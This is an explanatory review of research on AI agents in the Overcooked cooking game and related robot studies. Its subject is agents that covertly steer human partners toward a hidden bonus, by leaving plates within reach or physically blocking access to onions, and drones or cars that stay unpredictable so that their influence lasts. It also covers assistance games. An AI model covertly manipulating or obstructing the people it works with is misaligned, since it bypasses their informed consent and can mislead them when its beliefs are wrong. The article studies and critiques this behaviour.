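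The penalty does not confine the AI to copying whole games, because values can pass from one recording to another. Suppose that in one game a cook put a plate on a counter near their partner and nothing came of it. In another game, a cook happened to be near a plate when a soup was ready, picked it up, and delivered the soup ten steps later. Under the Human Deliver rule, that delivery is worth 40, so a ready soup with a plate near the human is worth 40 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 36.2. Putting the plate down leads to that situation, so the network learns to value the move at 0.99 × 36.2 ≈ 35.8. If the AI could carry the soup out itself in eight steps, it would earn 20 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 18.5. The AI therefore puts the plate down, although neither recording shows one cook passing a plate to another. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore later soups.)

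The AI knows about the bonus only in the sense that its training rewards included it. The method does not represent the fact that the human doesn't know about the bonus. The recordings show how people who don't know about it behave, and the AI learns which of its moves lead such people to the bonus.

### The plate on the counter

Hong and colleagues recorded 20 standard games of 1,200 steps in each of two kitchens. They tested the Human Deliver rule in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can reach some stations more easily than the other can. They tested the Tomato Bonus in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

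People play this simple game quite well, so the standard games contained few unusual moves. To get more variety, the researchers added five games in which one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters. The partner didn't know about the reward, and the pair coordinated badly. Although nobody in the recordings showed the AI how to pass a plate, these five games weaken the claim that it worked out its strategy unaided, because the researchers had rewarded some players for putting things on counters.

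Ten people then played with the trained agents, for a total of 30 games of 400 steps per kitchen and method. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* lists three methods that the researchers compared with offline reinforcement learning:

- an agent that imitated all the recorded play, a technique known as behaviour cloning,
- an agent that imitated only the best human games, which were the ten with the highest scores,
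- agents that practised with each other and used no human data.

With the Human Deliver rule, the offline agent and its partners averaged about 220 points, roughly 50% more than the next best method. With the Tomato Bonus, they averaged about 165 points, roughly double the next best. The offline agent also beat both imitators in the ordinary game with no hidden rule, but by a smaller margin.

The published example of the AI influencing the human comes from the Human Deliver games. The AI leaves a plate on a counter near the human and goes to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The human, who is holding an onion, drops it, picks up the plate, fills it and delivers the soup. This would work even if the human had no idea that a bonus existed, because a finished soup and a plate within reach are reason enough to serve the soup under the ordinary rules.

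The scores alone do not show how much people changed their behavior. If the best comparison averaged about 147 points in the Human Deliver games, that equals a little over seven ordinary soups. The same number of soups would earn 220 points if the human delivered half of them. But a faster AI could also help the pair reach 220 by making 11 ordinary soups, without influencing anyone. In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pots, so an AI on the ingredient side could secure the bonus by passing only tomatoes. The human would then make tomato soup because they had no other ingredients.

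The imitators were also a weak baseline in the bonus games. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so an agent that copied people who were not playing for a bonus had no way to pursue one. Part of the 50% gain therefore comes from comparing an AI that knew about the bonus with one that didn't.

Hong and colleagues ask whether their agent scored higher because it did its own share of the work better or because it changed what people did. They answer with the plate example, which comes from a single game. Stefanos Nikolaidis, who led the robot experiments on human adaptation, told Science News that he wished the researchers had better documented how their method changed people's behaviour.

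*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) later defined a robot's policy as influential if it earns more than the robot's original policy and the human follows a different policy in response. The plate clearly helps the score, but there is no evidence yet that it changes the human's policy. That policy may not change, since a person who always serves a ready soup when a plate is nearby is following the same rule as before, and the AI has only created the situation in which the rule applies. Hong and colleagues accept this description and treat the human's policy as fixed in the plate experiment. They designed another experiment for people whose strategy changes during the game.

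### Blocking the onions

If the human keeps walking towards the onions, the AI can stand in the way. Blocking loses time, so it is worth doing only if the human is going for onions. Suppose a soup will be ready to deliver in 30 steps, blocking delays it by six, and a blocked partner switches to tomatoes half the time. With the Tomato Bonus and the same discount of 0.99 per step, the soup is worth the following:

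| Human is heading for | AI carries on with its work | AI blocks the onions |
|---|---|---|
| Onions | 14.8 | 20.9 |
| Tomatoes | 29.6 | 27.9 |

The two cooks may be standing in the same places in both rows, so an AI that sees only the current situation can't tell the rows apart. It also has to estimate what its partner is trying to do. Hong and colleagues call this the partner's latent strategy, where "latent" means not directly visible in the data.

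Two networks estimate the human's strategy. An encoder condenses the last four situations into eight numbers, *z*, and a decoder tries to predict the human's action from *z* alone. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises sudden jumps from the previous estimate, because people seldom change plans at every step. The networks are not given a list of strategies, and none of the eight numbers has to represent a simple goal such as "wants onions".

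The AI then learns values Q(s, a, z), so the same move can have a high value against one strategy and a low value against another. The model also allows the AI's actions to change *z*. A block can therefore have a higher value because it turns the human towards tomatoes, even though it doesn't directly help make the soup.

This experiment used the Tomato Bonus in two more open kitchens, where the cooks can get in each other's way, again with 20 recorded games per kitchen. The researchers told one player about the bonus and told the other that they were missing some information. The informed players tried various ways of influencing their partners, so these recordings, unlike the earlier ones, contained examples of influence. The experiment tested whether the AI could learn when to use it.

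The same ten people played with four kinds of agent. The first imitated the recorded players. The second used offline reinforcement learning and saw only the current situation. The third also saw the recent history but wasn't separately trained to predict its partner. The fourth used the history to infer its partner's latent strategy. The two agents that saw the history did much better than the two that didn't, and the latent-strategy agent did best. According to Science News, inferring the partner's strategy raised scores by roughly 50% on average.

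In the published example, the AI blocks the way to the onions until the human turns towards the tomatoes, then goes back to its own work. The score comparison is more informative than the one in the plate experiment because all three reinforcement-learning agents had trained with the bonus, so knowing about it can't explain the differences between them. The agent with a history and the latent-strategy agent also had the same observations of their partner. Hong and colleagues suspect that it is easier to learn about the human first and then choose actions than to learn both in one network.

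In the recorded onion games, blocking may have worked partly because the players had heard that they were missing something and treated a blocked path as a clue. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* analyses a general form of this problem, in which a human guides a machine towards a shared goal and the recordings leave out what the human privately knew. Standard methods then give biased results because they can credit an action with an outcome that depended on the missing knowledge. The people who later played with the AI did not know the bonus rule, and any who did not know that a rule was missing could have mistaken the block for clumsiness. The AI's success suggests that an obstacle can redirect people whether or not they understand why it is there.

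### Ten people and no explanation

Only ten people took part, so the 30 games per condition were not independent tests. If the games were divided evenly, each person played three per condition and 24 in the blocking experiment alone. Over that many games, a person who could see the running score might have discovered the bonus with one AI and then known about it when playing with the next.

People's habits also shift as they play. In the human-AI Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the team's total stayed roughly constant from game to game, but the number of dishes each partner delivered changed. Under a Human Deliver rule, such a change would alter the score even if the AI did not steer the human. It should affect every method equally if the order of the agents is balanced, but with ten people even a small imbalance could matter.

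A more basic gap is that nobody told the participants about the bonus. Without a condition in which both players knew the rule, there is no way to tell how much of the information's value the AI recovered by steering. An average of 220 might be close to the best a fully informed pair could do, or far below it. There was also no condition in which the AI told the human that tomato soups are worth double, which might have achieved more than all the blocking.

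Evidence from other tasks suggests that telling the human partner could help. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-carrying task, a robot that gave spoken instructions worked better than one that only pushed, and people trusted the two about equally. People had less trust in a robot that announced it knew the best way, so telling people something does not automatically help.

*Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* starts from records of past behaviour, like Hong and colleagues, but uses them to produce short written tips. An algorithm compares workers' actions with those of the best policy and picks the tip that closes the most important part of the gap. In randomised experiments, the tips significantly improved people's management of a virtual kitchen. Although the participants were not working with an AI that had a secret rule, the result shows that a strategy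 learned from data can sometimes fit into a sentence people can use.

Hong and colleagues did not measure trust or awareness. Their appendix covers the situation features, the networks and the training settings, but contains no questionnaire. It is therefore unknown whether the participants noticed the bonus, realised that the AI was steering them, or minded. Their responses to the plate and the block could differ a good deal, since the plate offers the human something and the block takes an option away.

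The robot experiments give some reason to expect resentment. In the task with two bottles, Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested a robot that always moved towards the better bottle and ignored the person's joystick. People trusted it less than the robot that gave way to those who insisted. The onion-blocking AI in the published example also steps aside, but after the human has given up the onions. The experiment did not test whether people would accept this, or whether they would keep choosing tomatoes after the AI had gone.

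### Later experiments

No one appears to have repeated the hidden-bonus test. Later studies have examined parts of it, mostly in games where both players know the scoring rules.

The closest successor is *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026), which trains an AI to steer a team towards better ways of working together. Training starts with a collection of simulated teams. In this stage, an agent earns a bonus reward when its action makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely within the next few steps. One network predicts how likely the follow-up is from the situation alone, and another predicts it from the situation and the agent's action. If the action raises the probability, the agent receives the difference between the two predictions. For example, an agent could earn the bonus for putting a plate near a partner, well before anyone delivers a soup.

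The AI then learns to recognise which of the simulated teams the current game resembles. If *p*(m) is the estimated resemblance to team *m* and *S*(m) is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the current game has the quality

Q = Σ p(m) S(m).

For example, suppose two teams have qualities of 0.9 and 0.4. A game that resembles the first team 30% and the second 70% has a quality of 0.55. If the resemblance shifts to 60% and 40% a few steps later, the game's quality rises to 0.70, and the AI receives a steering reward proportional to the 0.15 increase. The AI receives no penalty if the quality falls.

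Thirty people took part in the human study: ten each played with just the AI, and 20 played in pairs with the AI as a third cook. Everyone knew the scoring rules, and nobody could speak. In a kitchen that needs a long chain of handovers, the steering AI and one human averaged 251 points. The averages were 217 and 174 when the human played instead with one of two AIs that had trained with varied partners but without steering. In the three-cook version of Forced Coordination, the steering AI's teams averaged 479, compared with 435 and 423 for the other AIs' teams. These were the significant results among 12 planned comparisons, so steering seems to help in some kitchens and make little difference in others.

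In a side experiment, Sheng and Paleja rewarded handovers directly, giving agents extra points whenever one put an item down and another soon picked it up. In simulations of the long-chain kitchen with three cooks, these agents scored 48 on average, compared with 105 for agents with ordinary training and 156 for agents trained with the influence reward. Some agents rewarded for handovers just kept passing items back and forth. Hong and colleagues' AI had no incentive to do this, because it earned nothing for passing a plate unless a delivery followed.

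*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also develops the idea of a latent strategy, but uses it to adapt to the human. Its AI trains on recordings of artificial agents, sorts their behaviour into types, and learns how to respond to each type. During a game, the AI keeps comparing its partner's actions with what each type would do, and it can revise its estimate of the partner's type if the partner changes strategy. In an online study with people, it performed better than earlier methods. The paper's version of Overcooked has bonuses for fast deliveries, but the AI has no private knowledge of them and does not try to steer the human towards a plan that only it can see.

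*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses influence for a different purpose, to obtain information that only the person has. Its robots choose actions that lead the person into situations where their next move will reveal what they want.

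## Does steering an uninformed partner last, and when is it manipulation?

Each game in Hong and colleagues' study lasted only 400 steps, which is too short to show what people do once they are used to an AI that steers them. Within a game, the influence lasted. Teams with the latent-strategy agent scored far more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, though some of that rise would have happened anyway because the pots start empty. A test with a scripted partner that always went for onions is better evidence of influence. Every method scored about the same with this partner, so the agent's advantage with people depended on people changing what they did.

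### How people adapt to a robot that steers them

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Shahabedin Sagheb and Dylan Losey of Virginia Tech and their colleagues studied people over longer series of encounters. They first tested a simulated self-driving car that earned reward for slowing the human driver down. The car treated each encounter as a separate game and assumed the human would respond to its move in the best way. Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. The ten drivers had practised alone until they consistently reached expert scores, so that the researchers would not mistake improving skill for resistance.

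At first, people tended to give way when the car pushed in. By the twelfth encounter, the online participants were passing it significantly more often, and the drivers were covering significantly more road. The online roundabout was an exception, because people there had rarely yielded to begin with. The car still used the same method, but people had learned to ignore or avoid it.

Sagheb and colleagues explain this with a model that has two layers. The driver's current strategy, *z*, might be cautious or aggressive. A second quantity, φ, describes how the driver changes strategy in response to the car, such as "slow down if it merges". Both can change from one moment to the next:

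z′ = gₛ(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ′ = gₗ(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

Here *s* is the situation on the road, a_R and a_H are the robot's and the human's actions, and gₛ and gₗ are the rules for short-term and long-term change. Earlier methods, including Hong and colleagues' agent according to the paper, let *z* vary but keep φ fixed. That agent can detect that its partner has switched from onions to tomatoes, but it cannot represent a partner who has grown tired of being blocked and now walks around.

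The proposed robot estimates *z* and φ from what the person does, then chooses actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one. An exact calculation is often too slow, so the researchers gave a flying drone a simpler rule, which was to maximise its ordinary reward plus λH(φ′). Here φ′ is the person's next belief about what the drone is trying to achieve, H is the entropy (uncertainty) of that belief, and λ sets how much it counts. The entropy is 1 bit if the person thinks the drone is equally likely to give way or not, and 0.47 bits if they are 90% sure. The extra term therefore rewards the drone for keeping people uncertain, and in practice the drone switched at random between giving way early and late.

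Eleven people walked back and forth building a tower of blocks while the drone crossed their path, 25 times with this rule and 25 times with the older method. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from them. In the final study, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the car, meeting each 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version used the older method, another added random noise to that method, and the third used the full two-layer model, which was the only one that still influenced people at the end. People rated the full model the hardest to predict and reported changing their own driving the most with it.

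Unpredictability has a downside. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, 30 people drove 20 rounds against each of three controllers for a merging car. The switching controller became unpredictable only when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield. The ratings are medians on a seven-point scale.

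| Controller | Effect on drivers over 20 rounds | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | They increasingly refused to yield | 5 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | They kept yielding | 2 | 2 |
| Switching | They yielded about as much as with the unpredictable car | 3 | 4 |

In simulation, a predictable car that asserted itself had no more influence than a predictable car that gave way. Mun and colleagues conclude that predictability itself undermines influence. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure of the car and aggressive when sure of it, which partly determined the result. The study with real drivers is stronger evidence.

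None of these tasks was a cooperative game. The first car gained when the driver lost speed, so a driver who understood this had good reason to resist. A cook who worked out why the AI was standing in front of the onions would want to fetch tomatoes, and the AI could stop blocking. An unaware cook is more like the driver, because this cook sees only a partner who keeps getting in the way. Whether steering lasts in a cooperative game probably depends on whether the human works out the reason for it, but no one appears to have tested this over repeated games. Making the AI's moves hard to interpret would be a poor way to make steering last, because its partner would have less chance of discovering the bonus.

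### Four criteria, applied to the plate and the block

Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 study that introduced the Overcooked kitchen to this research, later studied manipulation by AI systems. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation draw on four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The table applies these criteria to the two published examples of steering in the kitchen.

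| Criterion | Plate left within reach | Path to the onions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentive:** changing the person's behaviour raises the AI's reward in training | Yes, because a delivery by the human earns double | Yes, because a switch to tomatoes earns double |
| **Intent:** the behaviour looks like the result of reasoning or planning towards an objective | Uncertain, with one published game to go on | More likely, because the AI stops once the partner turns away from the onions |
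| **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change their behaviour | The plate is visible but the reason for it is not | The obstruction is obvious but the reason for it is not |
| **Harm:** the person is worse off overall than without the action | No loss of points or options | No loss of points if it works, but the person loses an option |

An incentive to change a partner's beliefs is, on its own, little evidence of manipulation. A tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises has this incentive, because it must change what students believe to be useful.

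Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues use the term to separate a systematic pattern from accidents, without implying that the system has a mind or carries moral responsibility. Several proposed tests require access to the system's model of the world, which is often implicit and hard to read. Hong and colleagues' blocking agent, for example, condenses its partner's strategy into numbers that need not match any goal a person could name. An outside observer can still check whether a system adjusts its behaviour to preserve its influence. Blocking meets a rough version of this test, because the AI does it only while there is something to change.

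Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. On their account, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. The block fits coercion better than manipulation, and Carroll made the same point to Science News. The plate is closer to a nudge, which changes the setting of a choice without removing any options. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges manipulate people.

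It is also unclear what the person must be unaware of for steering to count as manipulation. The cooks knew they were playing with an AI and could see every move it made, but they did not know the scoring rule that explained those moves. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adds that covertness can be a misleading test, since a guilt trip manipulates people openly.

A broader list of common reasons why influence can be unethical, from *SHAPE* (2023), separates the two cases more clearly. The reasons include secrecy about the influence's purpose, lack of consent, removing options, and serving outside interests at the person's expense. Both the plate and the block raise the first two concerns, but only the block removes an option. Neither serves an outside interest, because the human and the AI share the score.

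### Is a better score enough?

The best argument for steering is that the AI and the cooks shared a score. The cooks wanted points and didn't know a fact that would have helped them earn more, so the AI was helping them toward a goal they already had. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Science News that the approach could support people who don't know the best way to reach their goals. She suggested a fitness app that learns which notifications get its users to keep their exercise resolutions.

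A person who installs such an app has asked for the influence. The cooks had agreed to play a game, which is much weaker consent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives three conditions for valid consent: the person must be capable of giving it, informed, and free to refuse. The cooks could not give informed consent to being steered towards a bonus they had never heard of. Explaining the bonus would have informed them, and it would also have removed most of the need to steer them.

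Many people object to being influenced even if the result might be good. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others expected the AI to be biased. Carroll worries that an AI meant to help may do so in ways people dislike. He told Science News Explores, in *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, that blocking may be harmless in a game but could be dangerous if an AI blocked people's access to places or information.

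Steering can also create habits that outlast it. Brunskill's example is a recommender system that shapes its users "into being people who buy more or watch more". Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task kept making its errors when they later worked without it. Similarly, a cook who has learned to avoid onions without learning why could keep avoiding them in a kitchen where tomato soup is worth less, because only knowing about the bonus would tell the cook when to stop.

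On this evidence, leaving a plate within reach seems acceptable in a game where both players want the same points. Blocking someone's path is harder to defend if the AI could have told them about the bonus.

### When the informed partner is wrong

The case for steering assumes that the AI's private information is true. It had to be true in the kitchen game, because the researchers wrote the scoring rule and trained the AI on it. Outside a game, an AI often has to infer what people want from how they behave. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proved that a small error in the AI's model of people can produce an arbitrarily large error in the reward it infers. The paper also identified reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

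The earlier blocking example, in which a blocked partner switches to tomatoes half the time, shows the cost of such a mistake. Suppose now that onion soup always pays 20, while tomato soup pays 40 if the bonus is on and only 10 if it is off. With the timings and the discount unchanged, the soup has these expected values when the human is heading for the onions:

| | AI carries on with its work | AI blocks the onions |
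|---|---|---|
| Bonus is on | 14.8 | 20.9 |
| Bonus is off | 14.8 | 10.4 |

An AI that is certain of the bonus will block. If it is wrong, the team loses 4.3 points because the AI steered a human who was already making the right choice. An AI that steers better does more harm here, because a human who resisted would have limited the loss. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that influence under a wrong objective or a wrong understanding of the world can make people perform worse.

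### Disclosure, limits and uncertainty

One remedy is for the AI to tell people what it knows, so that they can judge for themselves. The closest test is Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-carrying experiment. Everyone adapted to a robot that told them which way to turn, but many doubted a robot that said it knew the best way. Neither robot explained that its sensors could detect the exit properly only if it faced the door, so the experiment did not test whether disclosing the reason works.

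An AI can also disclose that it might be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify images of invented tissue samples with advice from an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. On those samples, students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy made errors 29% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% of its advice was correct and 13% for those who had read that 20% was wrong. Only the difference between the uninformed students and those who had read that 20% was wrong was significant, and only in the second half of the assisted trials. The warning did not make students less likely to follow the AI's correct advice. In a later experiment, people with both the AI and a general warning still made more errors than people working without AI. This was an advice task with no shared score, but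 it suggests that a warning reduces but does not eliminate the harm from a mistaken partner.

Another remedy is to let people decide which kinds of influence they will accept. Carroll told Science News that the field does not yet have a way for people to specify that an AI may argue for a strategy but not force it on them. Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people beforehand how they would like to be influenced, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. No one appears to have tested such limits in a cooperative game. They would take some work to build, because an AI in Overcooked can block its partner just by standing in a certain square, and it may be there for other reasons.

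The remaining proposal is that the AI track its own uncertainty. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) recommends that agents stay unsure about their reward and refine their estimate from human feedback, but warns that a bad model of the human could leave them with a worse estimate than one a designer wrote by hand. In the example above, an AI that gives the bonus a probability *p* should block only if 6.1*p* is greater than 4.3(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above about 0.42. At the 30% chance used in the first tomato example, it should not block.

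Hong and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty a crucial next step, and their experiments did not include it. Sagheb's and Mun's robots track uncertainty about the human's strategy and beliefs but take their own goal as given. Even an AI that is unsure of its goal can be overconfident. If it put the chance of the bonus at 90% when the bonus was off, it would still block the onions. A limit set by the human would stop it, and disclosure might too, if the human could check the claim.

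## What can the AI do when the human is the one who knows?

So far the AI has known about the bonus and the human has not. Often it is the other way round, because people usually know better than a machine what they want. An AI that doesn't know the goal can't steer its partner towards it, so it has to work out the goal from what the human does and be of some use in the meantime.

The standard model of this situation is the assistance game, a cooperative game in which only the human knows the reward and the AI must learn it while helping. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its best-known form. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behaviour, and usually assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee as fast as possible is a poor teacher, because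 the robot never finds out where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot overheats. In the cooperative version, both players know that the AI is trying to learn.

The game has states, actions and transition probabilities, like the Dec-POMDP described earlier. It also has a parameter θ that determines the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions. Both players start out knowing the probability of each value of θ, but only the human sees the actual value. They see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The human therefore benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although the game doesn't directly reward either.

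Because θ is the only private information, the game is much easier to solve than a general Dec-POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the human's full knowledge to cut the computation by a further exponential factor, and drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

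*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs who play the same kind of game many times while the assistant sees only the human's actions. Its algorithms eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint plan would have earned in hindsight. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

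### When the human should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why the human's best move may not be the one that scores most by itself. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this will infer from two staples that θ is somewhere below 0.5, and from one of each that the two are worth the same.

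| Human makes | Value of the human's items | Robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each always leads to 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

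The same thing happened in a larger simulation, in which a program played the human and guided a robot across a grid while the robot tried to learn which areas were valuable. A demonstrator that only maximised its reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning into account visited the other good areas too. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did significantly better after the second kind of demonstration.

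With real people, it is hard to know how much they are teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should learn from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what they would have done with other goals. Choosing one of each means that θ is exactly 0.5 if the human is just working, but only that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55 if the human is teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing the best pair of policies assumes that someone can program both players, which is impossible when one of them is a person.

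### Helping, waiting and asking

In the kitchen, suppose that the human wants either tomato soup or onion soup, and that the AI thinks the two are equally likely. Kitchens are messy and people get distracted, so a pick-up is only a clue. A human who wants tomato soup picks up a tomato with probability 0.8 and otherwise an onion. One who wants onion soup picks up a tomato with probability 0.3. After two tomatoes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the human wants tomato soup as

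(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.64 / 0.73 ≈ 0.88.

Whether 0.88 is high enough depends on how many points a mistake loses. Suppose helping with the right soup adds 10 points, and putting the wrong ingredient in the pot loses 30. The AI can also ask the human, which always gets a true answer, but the interruption loses 6 points, so asking and then helping gains 4.

| Tomatoes seen | Probability of tomato soup | Value of helping with tomatoes | Value of asking |
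|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −10 | 4 |
| One | 0.73 | −0.9 | 4 |
| Two | 0.88 | 5.1 | 4 |

After the human picks up two tomatoes, the AI should help without asking. After one, asking is better than helping, but waiting for another pick-up may be better still. The next item is a tomato with probability 0.66, in which case the AI can help and expect 5.1 points. Otherwise it can ask and get 4. Waiting therefore yields 4.7 points on average, before accounting for the delay, and is the best choice as long as the delay lowers the score by less than about 0.7 points.

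*MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer people's goals as they act, describes a trade-off in when to decide what someone wants. An assistant that decides too late has little left to help with, but one that decides too early may have to undo its work. Asking the person doesn't always solve this. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* notes that "I want oatmeal for breakfast" leaves open the milk, the toppings and the order of the steps, and that a robot that asked about all of them would be a burden.

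That paper's alternative is for the robot to create the revealing situations mentioned earlier. The robot scores each situation by how much its predictions of the human's moves differ between goals, summed over every pair of goals. In the example above, the chance that the human picks up a tomato differs by 0.5 between the two goals. If the robot could arrange the counter so that the chances were 0.95 and 0.05, the difference would be 0.9 and a single pick-up would identify the goal with 95% confidence. The planner weighs this information against progress on the meal, because gathering information alone would not help the human.

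### Training with people who have odd habits

An AI can also learn to cope with private goals by practising with many partners who have them. Yu and colleagues introduced this method, hidden-utility self-play, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. It represents a person's habits as private rewards for events in the game. A simulated cook might lose points whenever it picks up an onion, or gain them for putting a dish on a counter, regardless of the official score.

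The researchers drew random weights for these events and trained a cook on each set, together with a partner that played for the official score. Many sets of weights produced the same behaviour, so the researchers kept only cooks that differed in how often each event happened. The final pool had 36 partners, half trained on private rewards and half on the official score. The AI then practised with all of them without being told which one it was playing with.

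The clearest test was the kitchen where people could choose between onions and distant tomatoes. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new AI averaged 278 points, compared with 16 to 23 for three AIs whose training partners had all played for the official score. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played with the AIs. When they could play however they liked, they ranked the new AI as the most helpful. When they played for points in the tomato kitchen, the new AI put the wrong ingredient into a pot of tomatoes 0.21 times a game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. It was also the only one that added a tomato to such a pot. In a kitchen with several recipes, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. The AIs differed little in two simpler onion-only kitchens.

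The AI plays for the official score and gains nothing from satisfying the human's private preferences, so this is not strictly an assistance game. It helps a human who prefers tomatoes because mixed soups earn no points, and it might have worked against a habit that lowered the team's score.

The results are from 2023, and hidden-utility self-play has since lost its lead. In the human study of *CooT*, 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four AIs in a ring-shaped kitchen. Hidden-utility self-play came last, averaging 40.5 points, while plain imitation averaged 51 and CooT 63.5. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. CooT learned from games with the same kind of simulated cooks, so the cooks probably don't explain hidden-utility self-play's low score. The difference is that CooT looks back over its last five games with a partner before choosing a move. With simulated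 partners, it kept improving for about 15 games, and it recovered within six games when the researchers suddenly swapped one partner for another.

### More goals than anyone could list

Early assistance games had around ten possible goals. In Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* (2025), the human wants to build a particular house in a version of *Minecraft*, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both gain 1 point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose 1 point whenever either does so incorrectly.

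An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues got somewhat better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this might give it an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

In their own method, a neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these estimates to simulate possible futures and picks the move that does best across them. It can start with jobs that hardly depend on the details, such as digging the foundation, and leave the decorations until it knows more. With a simulated human, it built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Assistants trained by imitation built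 3% or less.

The choice of simulated human mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of the human with real players building alone. The table shows each model's prediction error (lower is better).

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plays only for reward, two versions | 12.2 and 6.9 | 96% and 97% |
| Imitates recorded people | 1.9 | 17% |
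| Imitates people and plans ahead | 2.0 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The simulated humans that played only for reward were far too good at the game, and assistants trained with them helped the other simulated humans least.

Sixteen people then built the same house five times each, once for practice and once under each of four conditions, in varying order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human, who couldn't see the blueprint either. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. They were most impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

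### Partners who change their minds or adapt

The simple Bayesian calculation assumes that the human keeps the same goal. If the AI sees ten tomato pick-ups before the human switches to onion soup, the odds in favour of tomato soup will have reached about 18,000 to 1. Each onion pick-up divides those odds by 3.5, so the AI will still favour tomato soup after seven onions in a row.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* deals with this through a rule called fixed share. After each observation, the AI updates its weights in the usual way and then spreads a small fraction α of the total evenly over all the types of partner it knows. For *K* types,

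new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/K.

With two types and α = 0.1, the weight on onion soup never falls below 0.05. After the same ten tomatoes, two onions are enough to switch the AI's best guess to onion soup. The drawback is that the AI never becomes fully certain about a partner who doesn't change.

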